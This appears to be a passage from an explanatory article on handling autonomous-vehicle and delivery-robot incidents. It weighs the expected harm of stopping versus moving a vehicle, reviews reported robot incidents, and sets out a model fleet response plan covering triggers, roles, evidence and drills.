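total harm = harm of making the change + (risk per hour in the resulting state × hours spent there)

The operator works out the total expected number of serious injuries for each available step, including doing nothing, and chooses the step with the lowest total. A total of 0.01 means that operators could expect one serious injury if they took that step in 100 identical situations.

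Parts of this calculation already exist in the engineering literature. As Kröger and Brettin summarise it, *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* judges a stopped state by how often cars enter it, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves it. The last two factors make up the second half of the formula. *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, 2026) uses numerical risk limits for driving decisions, with separate limits for different levels of injury. Its simulated case includes a jaywalking pedestrian and a vehicle close behind that could run into the car, so the risks to both count in one decision.

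#### A car stopped on a ring road

Suppose a robotaxi loses its data link and stops in a lane of a ring road. Its sensors and brakes still work, and a crew needs two hours to reach it. All the figures are invented:

| Step | Harm of the change | Risk per hour afterwards | Hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the lane | 0 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Drive 3 minutes to an exit and park | 0.20 × 3/60 = 0.01 | about 0 | 2 | 0.01 |

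Driving is four times as dangerous per hour as standing still, but it lasts only three minutes, so staying costs ten times as much.

The high hourly figure for driving includes the risk of something going wrong on the way. Kröger and Brettin point out that a damaged car could swerve into the next lane and stop somewhere worse, or that a remote operator could lose the connection halfway. Other drivers may also have got used to the stationary car and be confused when it moves.

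The right containment step depends on how soon help can arrive. If a stopped car builds up risk at 0.05 an hour, the risk reaches 0.01 in 12 minutes. If a crew can clear the lane sooner than that, the car should stay where it is.

#### A car that may have hit someone

Suppose the car has hit something, and there is a 5% chance that a person is underneath the car. If moving would certainly cause that person a serious injury, the expected harm from moving is 0.05 serious injuries. The expected harm from waiting one minute in the lane for a remote assistant to look is 0.05 × 1/60, or about 0.0008.

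The advice reverses because the movement itself now causes the harm, and a short wait can prevent most of it. Even if the chance of someone being underneath were only one in 1,000, waiting a minute would still cause slightly less expected harm than moving without checking.

Waiting a minute before moving the car helps only if someone uses the time to check. If the assistant's check lowers the chance from 5% to 0.5%, the total expected harm from waiting and then moving is about 0.006. According to Kröger and Brettin, ISO 23793-1, an international standard on such stops, already requires human involvement before a car resumes its trip.

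### When the numbers are wrong

Nobody knows these risks precisely, and the risk levels in Kröger and Brettin's diagrams are only illustrative, but past incidents can provide limits. Police reported no injuries from the hundred cars that stood in traffic in Wuhan. If the cars were there for an average of an hour and a half, they spent a total of 150 hours in traffic, so by the rule of three the risk was probably below 3/150, or 0.02 an hour. The figure of 0.05 may therefore be too high for an average street, though a fast ring road is more dangerous than most.

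The planner can use ranges instead. Suppose the risk of standing in the lane is somewhere between 0.005 and 0.05 an hour, and the risk of driving is between 0.05 and 0.20:

| Time until a crew arrives | Staying | Driving 3 minutes to the exit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.0025 to 0.01 |
| 15 minutes | about 0.001 to 0.013 | 0.0025 to 0.01 |

With a two-hour wait, driving is at least as good as staying across the whole range. With a crew 15 minutes away, the ranges overlap, so the calculation doesn't show which step is better. The operator should then choose the step that is easier to reverse, which is staying, since the car can still drive off later.

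There is no time to do this calculation during an incident. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which drivers who took over from an automated car needed around 35 seconds to steer steadily. A remote assistant who has been watching other vehicles could easily need longer. The company should do the calculation beforehand for each common situation and give the machine and the staff a list of agreed steps.

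Hawkins and colleagues add that the people who decide which risks are acceptable often don't bear those risks themselves. A robotaxi company gains when its cars clear the road quickly, but anyone underneath a car bears the risk of a blind movement. The city and its emergency services should therefore see the agreed steps and be able to object.

### When the machine is wrong about its state

The Cruise car would have failed this test too. Its software had located the woman beside the car, so it would have assigned a very low probability to someone being underneath and calculated that it should move.

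The estimate has to include how often the sensors miss people. Take 1,000 cars in the same situation, 50 of which have someone underneath. If the sensors miss half of those people, they detect no one under the 950 empty cars and under 25 of the others. The chance that someone is under a car whose sensors detect no one is then 25/975, or about 2.6%. The expected harm from moving the car is 0.026, still about 30 times that of waiting a minute.

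A second source of information helps if it is independent, such as a camera under the car or a bystander on the phone. A remote assistant may not be independent, because the assistant usually relies on the car's own sensors. People also make mistakes. Hawkins and colleagues describe the unsafe override, in which an operator misunderstands what a machine is doing and takes control while it is behaving safely.

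Some fallbacks stop the vehicle without assessing its surroundings. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* argues that such a stop should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it ends well. A plan should list this kind of stop as a last resort and rate it as high risk.

### When someone exploits the choice

A predictable rule lets other people control the machine. If a delivery robot always stays put after touching a person, anyone can immobilise it by putting a foot against it. An intruder who knows that a fault report sends robotaxis to the nearest exit could jam that exit by sending false reports.

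The company can accept the first kind of abuse, because one stationary robot does little harm and a remote assistant can release it. For a step that affects many machines, planners should calculate how much harm it would do if the report were false. If that harm is unacceptable, the step needs a second source or a second person, or has to take effect in stages.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Combining the two examples exposes a more serious weakness. The car on the ring road has hit something, there is a 5% chance of someone underneath, and the crew is two hours away:

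| Step | Total |
|---|---|
| Stay in the lane for 2 hours | 0.10 |
| Drive to the exit at once | 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 |
| Wait a minute for a check, then drive | about 0.001 + 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.016 |

If a planner considers only the first two steps, following the rule means driving off when someone may be under the car. The planner misses the third step, which is much better. Every comparison should therefore include a short wait to find out more.

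Sometimes nobody can check, for instance if the link is down. The totals are then 0.10 and 0.06, and the figures are too rough to rely on such a small difference. Many people would also think it worse to drive over someone than to leave a well-lit car where another driver might hit it, though the formula counts the two injuries equally. A company can account for this by requiring a large margin, say a factor of ten, before any irreversible step. Here the car would stay, and the company would call the police to close the lane, which would shorten the two hours.

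Kröger and Brettin accept that an operator may face two unacceptable options. They suggest changing the operating domain so that a car doesn't drive where it couldn't stop acceptably.

### Why pavement robots need their own plan

Delivery robots are slow and fairly light, but they share pavements with pedestrians and cross roads. At about 6 pm on 26 October 2026, a Starship Technologies robot entered a crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply but still hit it. Standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026).

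The city's transport company said the robot then left the scene, which may be an offence. *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* (Loštšin, 2026) also reported that it had gone before the police arrived. Starship replied that its data showed the robot ending up in a safe place at the roadside and waiting there for some minutes, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Both accounts could be true if the robot waited there and then left before the police arrived. By the rule above, getting off the crossing was sensible because nobody was under the robot and traffic was moving, but those reasons did not justify leaving the area.

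After one of its robots misread a signal at a junction, Starship blamed night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals. It kept its robots away from that junction while it investigated. This quickly narrowed the operating domain, but other junctions also have bright advertisements, so a response plan should include a search for those junctions on the first day.

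In an Arizona lawsuit, a woman alleges that a Starship robot knocked her down in the autumn of 2023 while she was working as a parking attendant at Arizona State University (KYMA, *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries*, 2026). The robot backed into her unexpectedly, according to *Delivery robot disaster* (Weiss, 2026). *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) adds the allegation that it rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. No court has established this, but a robot that stays still after any contact could not ram someone repeatedly.

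These robots can also fail together. In Chicago, one deployment error rerouted several Coco robots at once as they left their station, and they clogged a sidewalk, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

### A model plan for a delivery robot fleet

The plan below is for a fictional company with 300 robots in one city. Each robot weighs about 40 kg and travels at walking pace. Each has a location tracker with its own battery and a separate controller that can brake the wheels.

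#### Triggers

UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, is built around the safety case. It uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim in that case no longer holds. If the company's safety case claims that its robots cross only on green, a single crossing on red starts the plan, whether or not anyone is hurt. The other triggers are:

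- contact with a person or vehicle, or someone on the ground next to a robot
- a robot off its route, or moving without a task
- a login from an unknown device, or a robot whose reported position disagrees with its tracker
- a call from the police, a dispatcher or a member of the public about a robot's behaviour
- the same fault in three robots within ten minutes, or more than five robots on one block

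The last line covers common-cause failures and alerts the person who can hold the whole fleet.

#### First minute

The robot takes the first step by itself:

| Situation | Agreed step |
|---|---|
| Contact with a person | Stop, and do not move in any direction until someone has accounted for that person |
| In the road, no contact with a person | Go to the nearest free kerb, stop and stay |
| Data link lost | Finish any crossing, then stop at the edge of the pavement |
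| Other fault on the pavement | Stop, leaving room for a wheelchair if possible |
| Suspected takeover | The separate controller brakes the wheels; if the robot is in the road, someone lifts it out |

A hijacked robot cannot be relied on to drive itself to the kerb, which is why the last step differs from the second.

A remote assistant opens the robot's cameras and speaker, asks whether anyone is hurt and calls the emergency services if so. The assistant can hold that robot, and any others due to pass the same spot, without asking permission.

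Firefighters cannot wait for that conversation. Tandon and colleagues list a 2025 case in which a food delivery robot blocked a fire engine, and stress that responders make decisions within seconds. Each robot therefore carries a visible brake release, a power switch and a phone number. The company gives fire stations and the police a one-page guide modelled on California's responder plans for cars. The brake release will also help thieves, but that risk is acceptable because responders need to clear the road quickly.

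#### First hour and first day

A technician reaches the robot within 20 minutes and secures it. Until the cause is clear, staff treat the incident as all three kinds at once: they keep the robot still and its computer on, copy its logs and leave its software alone. The response then divides:

| | Safety failure | Unexpected behaviour | Security compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | Help the injured; hold robots on the same route | Compare the robot's actions with its instructions; hold its software version if a second robot does the same | Isolate the robot, cancel its keys and hold any robot that was within radio range |
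| First day | Inform the authorities and the injured; find other places with the same conditions | Rate what the behaviour could have done; block it with a map change | Find the way in and close it for the whole fleet; ask the manufacturer for clean software |
| Before return | The repaired software handles the recorded incident and similar places | Staff can explain the behaviour, and it does not recur in tests | Clean software, new keys and no unexplained connections |

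If staff find evidence of an intruder in what looked like a safety failure, they add the steps in the last column and continue helping the injured.

#### Roles

Hawkins and colleagues warn that unclear authority between a person and a machine can itself cause unsafe actions. The same is true between people, so each role has one named holder per shift and a deputy:

- The **incident lead** establishes the facts and can stop the whole fleet alone.
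- The **remote assistant** controls the affected robot and speaks to people at the scene.
- The **field technician** secures the robot and can refuse any order to move it.
- The **security lead** cancels access and decides when to disconnect a robot.
- The **record keeper** logs when the company learned each fact and protects the evidence.
- The **contact person** informs the injured, the city and the regulators, using only facts the incident lead has confirmed.

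One person can order a stand-down, but a restart needs approval from both the incident lead and a safety manager who isn't responsible for delivery targets. The fleet stops in groups, starting with the robots nearest the danger.

#### Evidence

The record keeper collects the sensor recordings from five minutes before the trigger until the technician has secured the robot, along with every remote command, the assistant's audio, the software and map versions, and the cloud service's login records. The technician photographs the scene before moving anything and asks witnesses for contact details.

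The tracker's record and any street camera footage go in a separate file, because the robot did not produce them. In a dispute like the one in Tallinn, they could show when the robot left.

#### Drills

Hawkins and colleagues point out that operators lose the skill of taking over because they rarely have to do it. Every month the company runs one short, unannounced drill, rotating among the shifts. The scenarios include a dummy under a robot, a false order to stop the fleet, a dispatcher calling during a surge of requests, and a lost link while 20 robots are on crossings. Twice a year, firefighters try to move a robot using only the guide.

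Staff record how long each step took and whether the facts reached the incident lead. If a drill exceeds its time limit, the company changes the plan or the staffing and repeats the drill within two weeks.

The plan also needs this testing. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, acknowledges that its safety objectives for autonomous systems are not yet "proven through use".

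#### Return to service

The robots return to service when the company has repaired the cause of the failure or excluded the conditions that trigger it. For example, if a robot crossed on red, engineers replay the recording on the new software, then send supervised robots over a set number of similar crossings at night. The company uses the rule of three to choose that number before the tests begin.

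Ten robots go back first, in a quiet district with a technician nearby. If they complete a week without a trigger, 50 follow, then the rest. The company commits in writing beforehand to taking every robot off signalled crossings the same day if one crosses on red again.
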